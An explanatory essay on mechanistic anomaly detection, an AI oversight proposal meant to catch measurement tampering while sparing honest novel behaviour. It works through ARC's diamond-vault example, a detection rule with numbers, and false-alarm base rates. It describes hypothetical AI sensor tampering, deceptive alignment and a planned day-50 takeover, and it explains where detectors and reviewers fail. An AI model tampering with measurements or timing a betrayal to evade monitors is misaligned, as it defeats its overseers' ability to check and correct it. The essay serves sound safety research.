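# Telling harmless novelty from tampering when AI oversight works by flagging anomalies

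## The diamond in the vault and the search for the normal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed way to oversee an AI system whose work people cannot fully check. Overseers start with cases in which they are confident that a good-looking result really was good, and find out what inside the AI model produced it. When another good-looking result arrives, they test whether the same thing produced it, and raise an alarm if not. The main target is measurement tampering, which means making sensors or tests show a good outcome that did not happen. For example, an AI that writes software might edit the tests its program has to pass. A known weakness of the method is that it may also raise an alarm at benign novelty, which is an honest good outcome that came about in a way the reference cases do not contain. Most of the theory on this problem comes from the Alignment Research Center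 (ARC), a nonprofit research group that Paul Christiano founded.

### A vault, a camera and a predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the example that much of this work still uses. A diamond sits in a building full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other controllable devices). The owners can watch the diamond through a camera. They do not know how to combine the actuators to stop a sophisticated robber, so they leave that to an AI.

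The AI relies on a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor and picks one whose predicted footage looks good. To define what looks good, people rate predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, so the AI can defend the diamond in ways too complicated for its owners to follow.

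The search scores plans only by the camera footage they produce. Suppose one plan keeps the robber out, while another lets him take the diamond but leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. If both produce the same footage, they get the same score. If the photograph produces that footage more reliably than the locks do, the search will select the plan that uses it, even if nobody designed the search to deceive.

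Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example. Against a certain robber, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the theft and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore appears safe 2% of the time. But some action sequences share a harmless-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory, which can be a first step towards corrupting the camera. Given that feature, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and a 50% probability to the diamond appearing safe. A person who noticed the feature but didn't understand its significance would still expect the diamond to appear safe only 2% of the time. The paper uses these figures for a different purpose, but they also imply that a search for actions that make the diamond appear safe would favor sequences with this feature, because the diamond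 appears safe 25 times as often with them, almost always as a result of tampering.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent cameras and other sensors, but they do not want to rely on them. A capable enough planner may get around all the sensors at once, and owners who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI are already in an unstable position. Sending a guard to look does not solve the problem, because the guard's report is one more measurement. In the worst case they consider, the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself. The diamond stands in for people, and the underlying fear is that a powerful AI could choose futures in which humans look safe on every instrument, whatever has happened to them.

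### Why asking is not enough

If a predictor correctly forecasts that a photograph will be in front of the camera, it seems that it must contain that information somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report the information it has about the world when people cannot check the answer. Simple questions would be enough. If the owners ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get a truthful "no", they can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

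The natural way to build this is to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it. The owners train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would pass this training perfectly. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's conclusions about the diamond into human terms, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree as long as people can see what is going on. But if a theft leaves no visible trace and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If anything, training favours the simulator, because the training labels are human answers, and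 when a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator reproduces it while the translator is marked wrong.

Christiano and colleagues go through a series of repairs and find a counterexample to each. One repair has a person operate the vault, try to fool an onlooker, and then label the case from inside knowledge. A simulator that imitates a more thorough onlooker would still pass, and would fail only on tricks that depend on something no human knows. Another repair penalises complicated reporters, on the theory that simulating a whole person takes more machinery than looking up a fact. But the lookup takes more machinery as the predictor's model of the world gets larger and stranger, while simulating a person takes the same amount. These counterexamples show only that training could produce the simulator, not that it would. That is enough to rule out a proposal, because Christiano and colleagues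 wanted a method that works in the worst case.

In a 2021 appendix, Christiano and colleagues proposed examining the "reasons" behind a model's behaviour. This was the idea they were most excited about, but it was also one of the vaguest, and they admitted that they could not say what a reason was. The idea fits their example of a chair that somebody replaces with an identical one at 7:05. Philosophers can argue about what "the same chair" means, but the chair looks the same at 7:06 because somebody picked out a matching one, and it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Similarly, the owners of the vault don't need a full account of what happened to the diamond if they can find out whether the usual explanation for why the picture looks right is the true one.

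### The normal reason

By late 2022 this had become the main line of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Christiano described it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The proposal starts from a trusted set of reference examples in which people are confident that no tampering took place. In each example, the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.

On such a set, the predictor keeps producing a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, the views from several cameras agree, and the diamond stays in place from one moment to the next. Christiano wants to know how these particular weights (the numbers fixed by training) produce this pattern when run on these particular inputs. The fact that the predictor learned from real footage, in which diamonds stay put, doesn't answer his question because it only describes the model's history.

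Different predictors will expect the diamond to stay in the vault for different reasons. A crude predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they keep their properties. A sophisticated one might simulate light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, so that the diamond's permanence follows indirectly from the physics. The *mechanism* of a result is the part of a model's computation that produces it on a given input. The *normal reason* is the mechanism that explains the good-looking results on the trusted set.

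For each new prediction that the camera will show a diamond, the owners then test whether the diamond would appear for the normal reason. They do not have to understand the mechanism, only check whether it is the same one. They also do not have to list the possible forms of tampering in advance, which is important if the AI might devise forms that no human would.

In Christiano's illustration, a very quick robber removes the diamond between two frames of video and leaves a fake, so the image on camera does not change. In the trusted cases the image held steady because light kept reflecting off one stable arrangement of atoms, but now it holds steady because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in nearly the same way. Christiano argues that even a copy exact to the last atom would still not keep the image steady for the normal reason. The atoms in a diamond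 normally stay in place because their bonds withstand small disturbances, whereas the robber has caused an enormous disturbance and engineered it to leave the arrangement as it was. Christiano suggests that perhaps nobody can steal the diamond and keep it on camera for the normal reason. If some action did keep it there for the normal reason, one could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond.

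The test examines the predictor, so it can catch the robber's swap only if the predictor foresees it. A predictor that foresees the swap has to account for it to predict an unchanged picture. If the predictor doesn't foresee the swap, it expects an undisturbed diamond and predicts the same picture in the usual way, so the robber escapes notice. This is a real limit, but ELK only aimed to uncover what the AI knows.

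A more serious gap is that nobody has defined "mechanism". In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no adequate account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour. It was trying to build one from heuristic arguments, which estimate what a computation will do without proving it. The gap was still open in 2026. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the researcher Michael Winer wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the idea was mostly set aside while ARC worked on understanding why models perform well. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic about it. For now, "mechanism" is an informal term, explained largely through examples.

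### Odd inputs and odd mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection is older and simpler. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC explained it with the example of a widget factory. The people who run the factory don't know what a bad widget looks like, but they know that the average widget is good. So they measure every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements.

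In the vault, a method of this kind would look for something unusual in the footage or in the AI's actions. The footage helps little because successful tampering makes it look normal. The actions don't help much more, because the owners use the AI to find plans they could not have found themselves, so good plans may look strange too.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for anomalies in how a model processes an input. In the Alignment Research Center's formulation, *f* is a function that runs the AI model on an input and returns a number for some property of the model's output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set, *f*(*x*) varies around its mean E[*f*] for certain reasons. Given a new input *x*′, the task is to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*′) − E[*f*] those same reasons explain, regardless of how unusual *x*′ itself is.

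The two kinds of anomaly can therefore occur separately. In Xu's example of an odd input with a normal mechanism, a model that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any in its training data and adds them by its usual procedure. The factory's method would hold this input back, but a mechanistic detector should let it through.

An ordinary input can trigger an unusual mechanism. In one of Christiano's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. Suppose that in all the reference stories this happened because the model had not learned the answer. In a new story, the model has learned it but writes a wrong answer because the character would not know it or would lie. The question and answer could be worded exactly as before, even though the model produced the answer in a different way.

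Another of Christiano's toy problems has the same structure and is closer to the vault example. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Two sensors each watch a single cell. In every trusted example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the two sensors 200 steps apart. The readings match the trusted examples exactly, so a detector that uses only the readings cannot tell this case from the trusted ones. But a model that predicts the readings correctly has to track two gliders instead of one.

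So far the new mechanism in the vault has always been the robber's, but it could also be the AI's honest work. Suppose that nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases, so the diamond appeared on camera because everyone had left it alone. Then a robber comes, and the AI stops him with a defence that no one has seen before. The diamond is safe and the camera shows the truth. But the diamond is on camera because of the defence, and nothing in the trusted set worked that way, so a detector that flags new mechanisms may well flag this one along with the fakes, when the owners want it to flag only the fakes. Filan raised the same worry with Xu, using the example of an AI that invents new drugs to keep people healthy, and Xu called it "in some sense, the heart of the issue".

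## Why a detector that catches tampering also flags a new defence

What Xu called the heart of the issue is easiest to see in a concrete detection rule, such as the one Christiano gave in the appendix to the Alignment Research Center's post on mechanistic anomaly detection. A worked example with a few numbers shows that the rule flags a photograph in front of the lens and a brilliant new defence for exactly the same reason. It also shows which false alarms the vault's owners could eliminate.

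### The rule step by step

So far, the vault story has had one normal reason for the diamond to look safe, but a messy trained model may have many. Christiano imagines a thousand separate heuristics that could each explain why an image doesn't change over time. The best explanation of why the diamond so often looks safe might well include tampering too. Even if none of the trusted examples involves tampering, they are drawn from a wider range of situations in which it may have some small probability. So the owners can't just check whether the full explanation accounts for a new result, because it could also account for a tampered one.

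Christiano's answer is to leave parts of the explanation out and see what it still accounts for. A *sub-explanation* keeps some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and drops the rest. The owners don't know which mechanisms are bad, but if they prepared the trusted set carefully, they may be able to put a limit on how much of the good-looking result the bad ones produce there. The rule then has four steps:

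1. Explain why the diamond so often looks safe on the trusted set.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share tampering and other bad reasons could have in that result.
3. Call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the result on the trusted set. For all the owners know, any of these could be the complete list of good reasons.
4. When the diamond looks safe on a new input, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of that result. If it accounts for too little, flag the input.

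In the simplest setting, there are *N* reasons that never overlap, and reason *k* makes the diamond look safe with probability *p*ₖ. A set *S* of reasons is plausibly good if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N). A new input's score is the smallest fraction of the result that any plausibly good *S* accounts for. Christiano expected real explanations to be harder to separate but was optimistic that the same idea would work for them.

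Taking the smallest fraction makes the rule cautious, because one sub-explanation that fails on the new case is enough to raise the alarm. In the Alignment Research Center comment thread under the post, Ramana Kumar objected that an explanation could fit all the trusted cases and also fit a new case in which the diamond is gone. Christiano replied that this does no harm as long as some other sub-explanation fits the trusted cases and fails on the new one.

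### Four reasons for a safe-looking diamond

Suppose the full explanation contains four reasons for the result. Usually nobody tries to rob the vault. Occasionally somebody tries and a familiar lock stops them. The predictor also gives a small probability to each of the other two reasons, a clever defence that the AI has never used and tampering. The owners set ε at 0.001, so a plausibly good set of reasons has to account for at least 0.999 of the result.

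| Reason the diamond looks safe | Share on the trusted set | Share left if dropped alone | Verdict at ε = 0.001 | Verdict at ε = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | 0.9800 | 0.0200 | pass | pass |
| Known lock | 0.0195 | 0.9805 | pass | pass |
| Clever new defence | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | flag | pass |
| Tampering | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | flag | flag |

Cases where the known lock stops a robber are rare, but without the lock the other reasons account for only 0.9805 of the result, which is below the threshold. Every plausibly good set therefore has to include the lock, and a new case in which the lock stops a robber passes. Leaving out both the new defence and tampering still accounts for 0.9995, which meets the threshold, so "no robbery" and "known lock" together make a plausibly good set. That set accounts for none of the result when the new defence saves the diamond or when a robber fakes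 the picture. Both cases score zero, so the score does not show whether the diamond is still in the vault.

When each result has exactly one reason, the procedure flags a result if its reason had a share of ε or less. This rule depends only on how common the reason was, so it flags results with rare reasons whether or not those reasons are honest.

A smaller ε would help in this example. At 0.0002 the bar rises to 0.9998, so the owners can no longer drop the new defence but can still drop tampering. This works only if ε is between 0.0001 and 0.0004, and the owners know neither figure. They have an upper limit on the share of bad reasons, and they will be inclined to set that limit high out of caution. It also works only because the defence was four times as likely as tampering. If the defence's share had been 0.00001, no setting would have worked, because any ε large enough to catch tampering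 would also catch the defence. The same may easily be true of an honest mechanism that is rarely needed in the trusted situations.

### Three paths to the same picture

Christiano makes the same point with a causal graph. The diamond is safe if nobody tries to steal it, or if somebody tries and a clever defence stops them. In both cases, the safe diamond produces an undisturbed image on the camera and an undisturbed reading on the pressure plate beneath it. A robber who takes the diamond can produce the same image and reading by tampering with the sensors, along a path in the graph that never passes through "the diamond is safe".

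The owners want to separate tampering from everything else. Christiano thought the rule could probably distinguish tampering from a successful defence. But he said the detection "may work too well", because it may also distinguish a successful defence from a night when nobody came. With only quiet nights in the trusted set, the rule would then flag the defence along with the tampering.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the aim was to detect tampering using only the fact that it is "weird", but a new defence can be weird too. Better tools for recognising mechanisms could make this problem worse, because a blunter detector that couldn't tell a defended vault from an undisturbed one would let the defence through. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found early evidence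 of similar behaviour in a working detector. Their method, which measures how far trusted samples explain a model's output, seemed to flag merely unfamiliar images as well as ones with a planted trigger. They count this as a strength, which it is if the goal is to find anything unusual.

How much this matters depends on what people want the AI for. Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Research Center post, argued that the important cases typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. If an AI designs a drug for a cancer nobody could treat before, there are no earlier cures to compare it with, so the drug can't work "for the normal reason". Christiano answered that the patient can *stay healthy* for an unusual reason, as long as they *appear on camera* for the normal one. He sketched a way to separate the two, using a pair of sensors to locate the point where the honest paths meet.

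Christiano also thought the method would be useful even if this problem stayed unsolved. An AI that couldn't use some kinds of new mechanism might still be superhuman, because it could carry out plans no person understands as long as the diamond appeared on camera in the usual way. He added that how far this holds depends on how the model organises its reasoning, which nobody can know in advance.

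### False alarms with nothing new in the world

The rule can also flag an ordinary case. In Christiano's example, ε is one billionth and the diamond looks stable because of a billion equally important kinds of object permanence (the tendency of things to stay as they are). In a new case, the diamond looks safe because of kind number 79,927,168. That kind accounted for only a billionth of the result on the trusted set, so a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave it out, and the rule can't distinguish the new case from tampering.

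Taken literally, Christiano's example has an alarm going off in every case, because each of the billion kinds is as easy to drop as any other. He calls such failures "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable", but "manageable" fits better than "mild". If the owners halve ε, all the alarms stop at once, because dropping any one kind then exceeds what the rule allows. However, the owners must then be confident that bad reasons had a share of less than half a billionth, which requires a cleaner trusted set.

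His other remedy is to ask the AI for a distribution of plans that relies on the various kinds of permanence in roughly their usual proportions. Dropping one kind then lowers the result across all the plans by about a billionth, as it did on the trusted set. If one plan in ten relied on tampering, dropping tampering would lower the result by a tenth, which would clearly not match the trusted set.

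Neither remedy helps much when the vault's trusted set contains no robberies. A smaller ε doesn't help if the defence was no more likely than tampering to begin with, and the AI can't match the usual mix of reasons when that mix contains nothing for stopping a robber. Xu draws this distinction in the interview with Filan, dividing mechanistic anomaly detection into an in-distribution problem and an out-of-distribution one. In the first, new cases come from the same range of situations as the trusted ones, so the owners can reduce false alarms by collecting more data. In the second, the situations have changed, and more data of the old kind won't include the new ones.

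### Conditions that never varied in training

For some changes, no choice of ε works. Filan asked Xu about an AI that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Each morning it checks the date, sees that day 50 hasn't come, and behaves. If training stops at day 40 and the owners run the system until day 60, they will have seen only good behaviour during training. One could argue that on day 50 the AI is still following its plan, as it did every other day.

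Xu replies that an explanation of the good behaviour must include the reason the AI never attacked anyone during training, which is that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the old explanation fails and the detector should raise an alarm, even if it can't tell what the AI is about to do. Christiano applies the same idea to a model that considers on every input whether to tell the truth or betray its owners, and always chooses the truth in training. A sub-explanation can replace that decision with a fixed "tell the truth" and still account for everything on the trusted set, but it can't account for the model's output when the model decides to lie.

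Putting in a fixed value loses nothing on the trusted set, so the resulting sub-explanation is plausibly good however small ε is. This works very well for catching an AI that waits for an opportunity to tamper, but many harmless things are also constant in training. Xu gives the example of the calendar year. If every training case came from before 2024, "it is not yet 2024" was always true in training, and a system still running in January 2024 encounters a value that never appeared there. He expects a detector that always flags such changes to flag too much. Filan added that a change like this can affect a lot of a model's behaviour, and recalled Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, arguing with users who insisted that the year was 2023.

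Christiano's rule is slightly less strict than "flag any constant that changes". Fixing the year at 2023 raises an alarm only if the result depends on the model using 2024 as the year. If the diamond would look safe either way, the sub-explanation with the old year still accounts for it. But suppose the software licence for the lock runs out on New Year's Eve and the AI renews it in response to the date. The diamond is then safe only because of the new value, so the rule can't distinguish an honest renewal from the attack on day 50.

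### Why a sub-explanation may not pick its cases

So far, a sub-explanation has kept or dropped whole mechanisms. If it could also keep or drop individual inputs, the rule would be useless. Someone could remove only the new input from the full explanation, and the remainder would still explain almost all of the result on the trusted set but none of the result on the new input. This works for any input, so the rule would flag everything.

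Christiano therefore requires that choosing a sub-explanation should be like picking out terms from a sum. It must not be like training a classifier that can sort cases into good and bad as it pleases. (He describes the danger the other way round, as always being able to find a plausibly good reason that *does* explain the case. Since the rule takes the minimum, the damage comes from the reasons that don't.)

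*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) contains a theorem about a related problem that shows how damaging this kind of freedom can be. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a yes-or-no function from a fixed class and then receives a random input. The attacker replaces the function with another from the class that gives a different answer on that input but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs. A defender sees either the original function with an ordinary random input, or the replacement with the attacker's input, and has to say which.

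The best success rate the defender can guarantee with unlimited computing power is max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)), where *d* is the class's VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of yes and no answers. At ε = 0.001, the defender can be reliable only if *d* is well below a thousand. In a richer class, the attacker can change the answer on one input and leave the rest of a large set untouched, so the other answers don't help the defender detect the change. The theorem is about an attacker choosing a function, so it doesn't directly cover sub-explanations. But its lesson is the same, that a small ε gives no protection if the available choices can single out one case at a time.

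### How finely to divide the mechanisms

The rule's verdicts depend on how someone drew up its list of mechanisms, even when the model, the trusted set and ε stay the same. A billion kinds of object permanence set off an alarm every time if the explanation lists them separately, but if it treats them as one general tendency, that tendency accounts for nearly the whole result and never sets off an alarm.

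The result for the four-reason vault also depends on how mechanisms are grouped. If "known lock" and "clever new defence" count as a single mechanism, "something stops the robber", their joint share is 0.0199. At ε = 0.001 the owners can't drop a share that large, so the new defence passes and tampering is still caught, which is the result they want. But if all three responses to a robbery count as one mechanism, "something keeps the diamond on camera despite a robber", the share is 0.0200 and tampering passes as well.

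Whether the rule flags Xu's example of a model adding larger numbers than any it saw in training depends on how the model's computation is divided into parts, even though it uses its old algorithm. Suppose all the training sums stayed below a thousand. If the model runs one procedure over every column of digits, it handles the thousands column the same way as the others. If it has separate circuitry for each column, the circuitry for thousands always gave zero in training. A sub-explanation can fix that output at zero and still explain the trusted set equally well, so the rule will flag the first sum above a thousand.

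Filan pressed Xu on this with the example of an AI journalist reporting on a strange, short-lived coup attempt in Russia. Xu hoped the detector would accept the story if the AI still reported what its cameras showed, and flag it if the AI started making things up. But an AI running the Russian military would have to work out how to respond to a mutiny it had never considered. Filan compared this to a person learning chess, who has to start thinking about tempo and position. At a very high level of description, the chess player still reasons as before, but so does an AI that always waits until it can take over and then does. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection". He restated it with the example of a meteor heading for Earth, where people want the AI to do something wild to deflect the meteor but don't want it to use the distraction to start a rebellion.

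Tampering limits how coarse the division can be. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a model that often predicts a smiling human face on camera. The explanation has to distinguish a model that predicts a person will be in front of the camera from one that predicts somebody will make the camera show a picture of a face. "The model predicts that the camera will show a face" is true of both, so it is too coarse. Kumar feared that the model itself might divide cases in the wrong place, using an alien notion of object permanence that fits every trusted case and also covers a theft. Christiano found no concrete example of this and tentatively thought it couldn't happen, though he said settling the question would need a clearer definition of "explanation".

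There is no comparable limit on how finely mechanisms may be divided. Filan imagined that the devil appears and will spare the diamond only if the AI beats him at chess. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism from building walls against robbers. He had earlier hoped that at least the AI's planning might count as the same mechanism, but he called that hope "kind of iffy given I don't really know what I mean by mechanism". When Christiano took charge of the Alignment Research Center again in 2026, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he still expected explanations to help define an AI's goals through the causes of what people observe. He had spent little time on the details recently because he thought the main bottleneck would probably be finding explanations at all.

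## Flagging everything new and reviewing it

The vault's owners could have the detector flag both new defences and new tricks, and leave people to tell them apart. In the interview with Filan, Xu calls this the naive thing he would like to do. The owners list every mechanism that was active in the trusted cases and flag any result produced in another way. They inspect each flagged case carefully and, if it proves harmless, add its mechanism to the list.

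This may be enough to catch a sudden betrayal, such as the one the AI in Filan's example planned for day 50. Such a betrayal can result from deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves some aim of its own, and stops when that changes. The betrayal comes from a mechanism that isn't on the list, so it sets off the alarm, and the owners can shut the system down and retrain it on that case.

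Flagging a few harmless cases does little harm here, because the reviewers only have to recognise a betrayal when they see it. Xu's example is an AI that goes from harmless work to stabbing people, which is easy to judge. Christiano draws a similar distinction in the Alignment Research Center post. He writes that a solution to ELK has to work in situations unlike the training data, but that against deceptive alignment it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and oversee it more closely.

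The owners may also keep much of what they wanted from the AI, if Christiano is right that a system barred from some new mechanisms can still be superhuman.

### How quickly the false alarms should fall

Xu also argues that the alarms will be few. Suppose the owners have *n* trusted cases, and that these and all future cases are independent draws from one unchanging range of situations. If the AI never tampered in a million such cases, it can't be tampering much more often than once in a million cases, or the owners would probably have seen it. Likewise, an honest mechanism that never appeared in a million cases must be rare, so it will rarely set off an alarm. Xu concludes that the false alarm rate is of order 1/*n*, and that the owners can lower it by collecting more data.

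This works for any single mechanism, but the false alarms from all the unseen ones add up. Suppose each honest result has exactly one mechanism, and mechanism *k* occurs with probability *p*ₖ. The chance that mechanism *k* is missing from the trusted set is (1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ, so the expected false alarm rate on the next case is the sum of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ over all mechanisms. Each term is largest when *p*ₖ is about 1/*n*, where it is roughly 0.37/*n*. With *K* honest mechanisms, the rate is therefore at most about 0.37*K*/*n*.

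For the thousand heuristics that Christiano imagined, a million trusted cases would keep the expected rate below about 1 in 2,700, and ten million would keep it below about 1 in 27,000. That matches Xu's claim up to a constant factor. But Christiano's other example had a billion equally common kinds of object permanence. A million trusted cases can contain at most a million of those, so about 99.9% of new honest cases would raise an alarm even though nothing in the world had changed. Xu's bound is useful only if the trusted cases far outnumber the mechanisms, and the number of mechanisms again depends on how finely somebody divides them.

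The owners could at least find out which situation they are in. If *n* + 1 independent cases are shuffled, each is equally likely to come last. The chance that the last case has a new mechanism is therefore the expected number of mechanisms that occur exactly once among the *n* + 1 cases, divided by *n* + 1. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. If 300 mechanisms occur only once in a million trusted cases, the owners should expect about 3 false alarms in the next 10,000 cases. The count requires a method that can tell when two cases share a mechanism, and the owners can't run it on a real model without a definition of "mechanism".

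### When the situations change

The bound fails when new cases stop resembling the old ones. If robbers learn about the diamond and one comes every week, the detector will flag each new defence until someone approves it, no matter how many nights without a robber are on record.

Slow change is easier to handle. Filan asked Xu about an AI that improves the sensors, or that helps the people who watch them by keeping those people healthy and alert. These improvements would change how the readings relate to each other, so a detector might flag them. Xu replied that the owners can collect a new trusted set and retrain if the changes are slow and the owners can still verify after each one that nothing is wrong.

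Xu described a vault with five cameras whose owners add a sixth. The AI will ignore the new camera when it chooses actions, because the old trusted set defines a safe diamond by five views. The owners can use those five cameras to pick out good cases, record what all six show, and use the recordings as the new trusted set. Some cameras have to stay unchanged at every step, because if somebody replaces them all at once, the owners have nothing to check the new ones against. Xu said he had not thought this scheme through and mostly regarded the question as outside the scope of his work.

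Xu thought listing and reviewing would be adequate in a world that doesn't change too fast, where the AI doesn't have to take new actions that people can't understand and reviewers can take their time. If research produced only this version of mechanistic anomaly detection, he expected it to help with deceptive alignment, or possibly just some cases of it, and to give a "not that useful" form of ELK.

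### Reviewers who cannot tell

Christiano names two situations in which an alarm followed by a shutdown may not be enough. Stopping the system even briefly could cause a catastrophe, or nobody may be able to supervise the flagged case adequately. The vault example has both problems. The alarm goes off while the robber is at the door, so the owners may lose the diamond if they pause the AI. If they review the case instead, they have footage of a diamond and a sequence of actions too complicated for them to follow. If they could tell a real defence from a fake on that evidence, they would not have needed the detector. They now know which case to worry about, but they still have to work out whether the diamond is safe, which is the question ELK started from.

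*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) builds this limit into its test data. The trusted set contains only cases in which every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted set also includes fake positives, cases in which all the measurements look good only because of tampering. A detector may train on the untrusted cases but gets no labels separating real positives from fake ones, even for a small sample, because these cases represent ones that the overseers don't understand. The review step in Xu's procedure assumes that people can get those labels after an alarm.

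Reviewers could judge the alarms for some kinds of work. Roger and colleagues give the example of AIs that run a power plant, which might fail by buying electricity and reselling it instead of generating any, or by hacking the meters. These failures are concrete and show up soon, so an inspector has something definite to look for. They contrast this with AI alignment research, where people may be able to recognise a full solution but be terrible at judging the steps towards one. A reviewer who received an alarm about one of those steps would have little basis for judging it.

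Wrong approvals are also unusually harmful in this procedure. A reviewer who approves a case of tampering adds its mechanism to the list, so the detector will ignore every later case of the same kind.

### Ten true alarms among ten thousand

Even reviewers with perfect judgement need time, and tampering may be very rare. Suppose an AI takes a million actions a day and 10 of them are tampering. A detector catches 99% of the tampering and wrongly flags 1% of the honest actions. Each day, the detector will raise about 10 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

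In general, if π is the share of actions that are tampering, *t* the share of tampering that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest actions it flags, then

P(tampering | alarm) = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

Half the alarms are true when true and false alarms are equally common, which here requires a false-alarm rate of *f* = 9.9/999,990, or about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all the possible improvement comes from lowering *f*, because a detector that caught every case of tampering would add only one true alarm every ten days.

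Now suppose the detector never mistakes a familiar mechanism for a new one, but 2% of honest actions work in some new way and it flags them all. That makes 20,000 false alarms a day. Recognising mechanisms more accurately wouldn't remove any of them, because these mechanisms really are new.

| What the detector flags, besides 99% of tampering | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true | Reviewers needed |
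|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of honest actions | 10,000 | 0.1% | 104 |
| The 2% of honest actions that are new | 20,000 | 0.05% | 208 |
| 1 honest action in 100,000 | 10 | 50% | less than 1 |

The last column assumes that each review takes five minutes and that reviewers work eight hours a day. These assumptions are optimistic if reviewers have to understand a plan that no person could have thought of.

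Adding harmless mechanisms to the list might greatly reduce the reviewers' work. If the 20,000 new actions rely on only 50 new mechanisms, reviewers can examine 50 cases and expect few alarms the next day. But if every new action has its own mechanism, each review settles only one case and the alarms continue. The owners would therefore prefer to define mechanisms broadly, but then each wrong approval lets more tampering through. Suppose the 10 daily cases of tampering all work differently and reviewers wrongly clear one in a hundred of those they see. They will add a tampering mechanism to the list about every ten days, and even that error rate seems optimistic for people who see 2,000 harmless cases for every case of tampering.

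In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied the same formula to systems that watch computers for break-ins. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system's usefulness more than the share of attacks it catches, and that an acceptable rate might be around 1 in 100,000 false alarms. Ten years later, in *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators of real networks so seldom used the anomaly detectors that researchers kept proposing. Part of their answer was that ordinary traffic varies so much that something unusual is always happening, and it is rarely an attack. They also pointed out that an operator who learns that some traffic is unusual still has to find out what it means. The vault's owners have the same problem when their detector flags an AI's plan as unusual.

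### Discarding a sample or stopping an action

False alarms are less of a problem in training, where the owners can discard a suspicious sample without having it reviewed. Roger and colleagues think it plausible that aggressively filtering out a fixed percentage of the most suspicious-looking action sequences would be enough to avoid tampering in practice. The percentage is hard to choose because the owners don't know how much tampering there is. If they discard 10% of the samples when only 1% involve tampering, at least nine in ten of the discarded samples involve no tampering.

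Roger and colleagues also describe a way to set the threshold based on the share of fakes the owners are willing to let through. They tried it on small Python programs that simulate the diamond in the vault. They fitted two bell curves to the detector's scores for unlabelled cases in which all the measurements looked good, took the lower-scoring curve to be the fakes, and set the threshold to miss 5% of them. When checked against the true labels, two of their detectors missed 3.8% and 3.5%, which is close for a method that uses no labels.

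That controls the misses but not the false alarms. The first detector had an AUROC of 0.93. If its two curves were equally wide, a threshold that missed 5% of the fakes would also discard about a third of the real positives. The untrusted training data for this task contained 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fakes, so the owners would lose roughly 2,600 real positives to remove 1,900 fakes. They might well accept that, since the share of fakes in the remaining data would fall from 20% to about 2%. In live use, however, flagging a third of real positives would be unworkable.

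Roger and colleagues warn that a threshold may be harder to find on real data, where the scores of the real or the fake positives could form several clusters. Benign novelty could easily produce an extra cluster. If honest but unfamiliar solutions score about as low as the fakes, a two-curve fit will count them as fakes, and the owners will unknowingly set the threshold in the wrong place.

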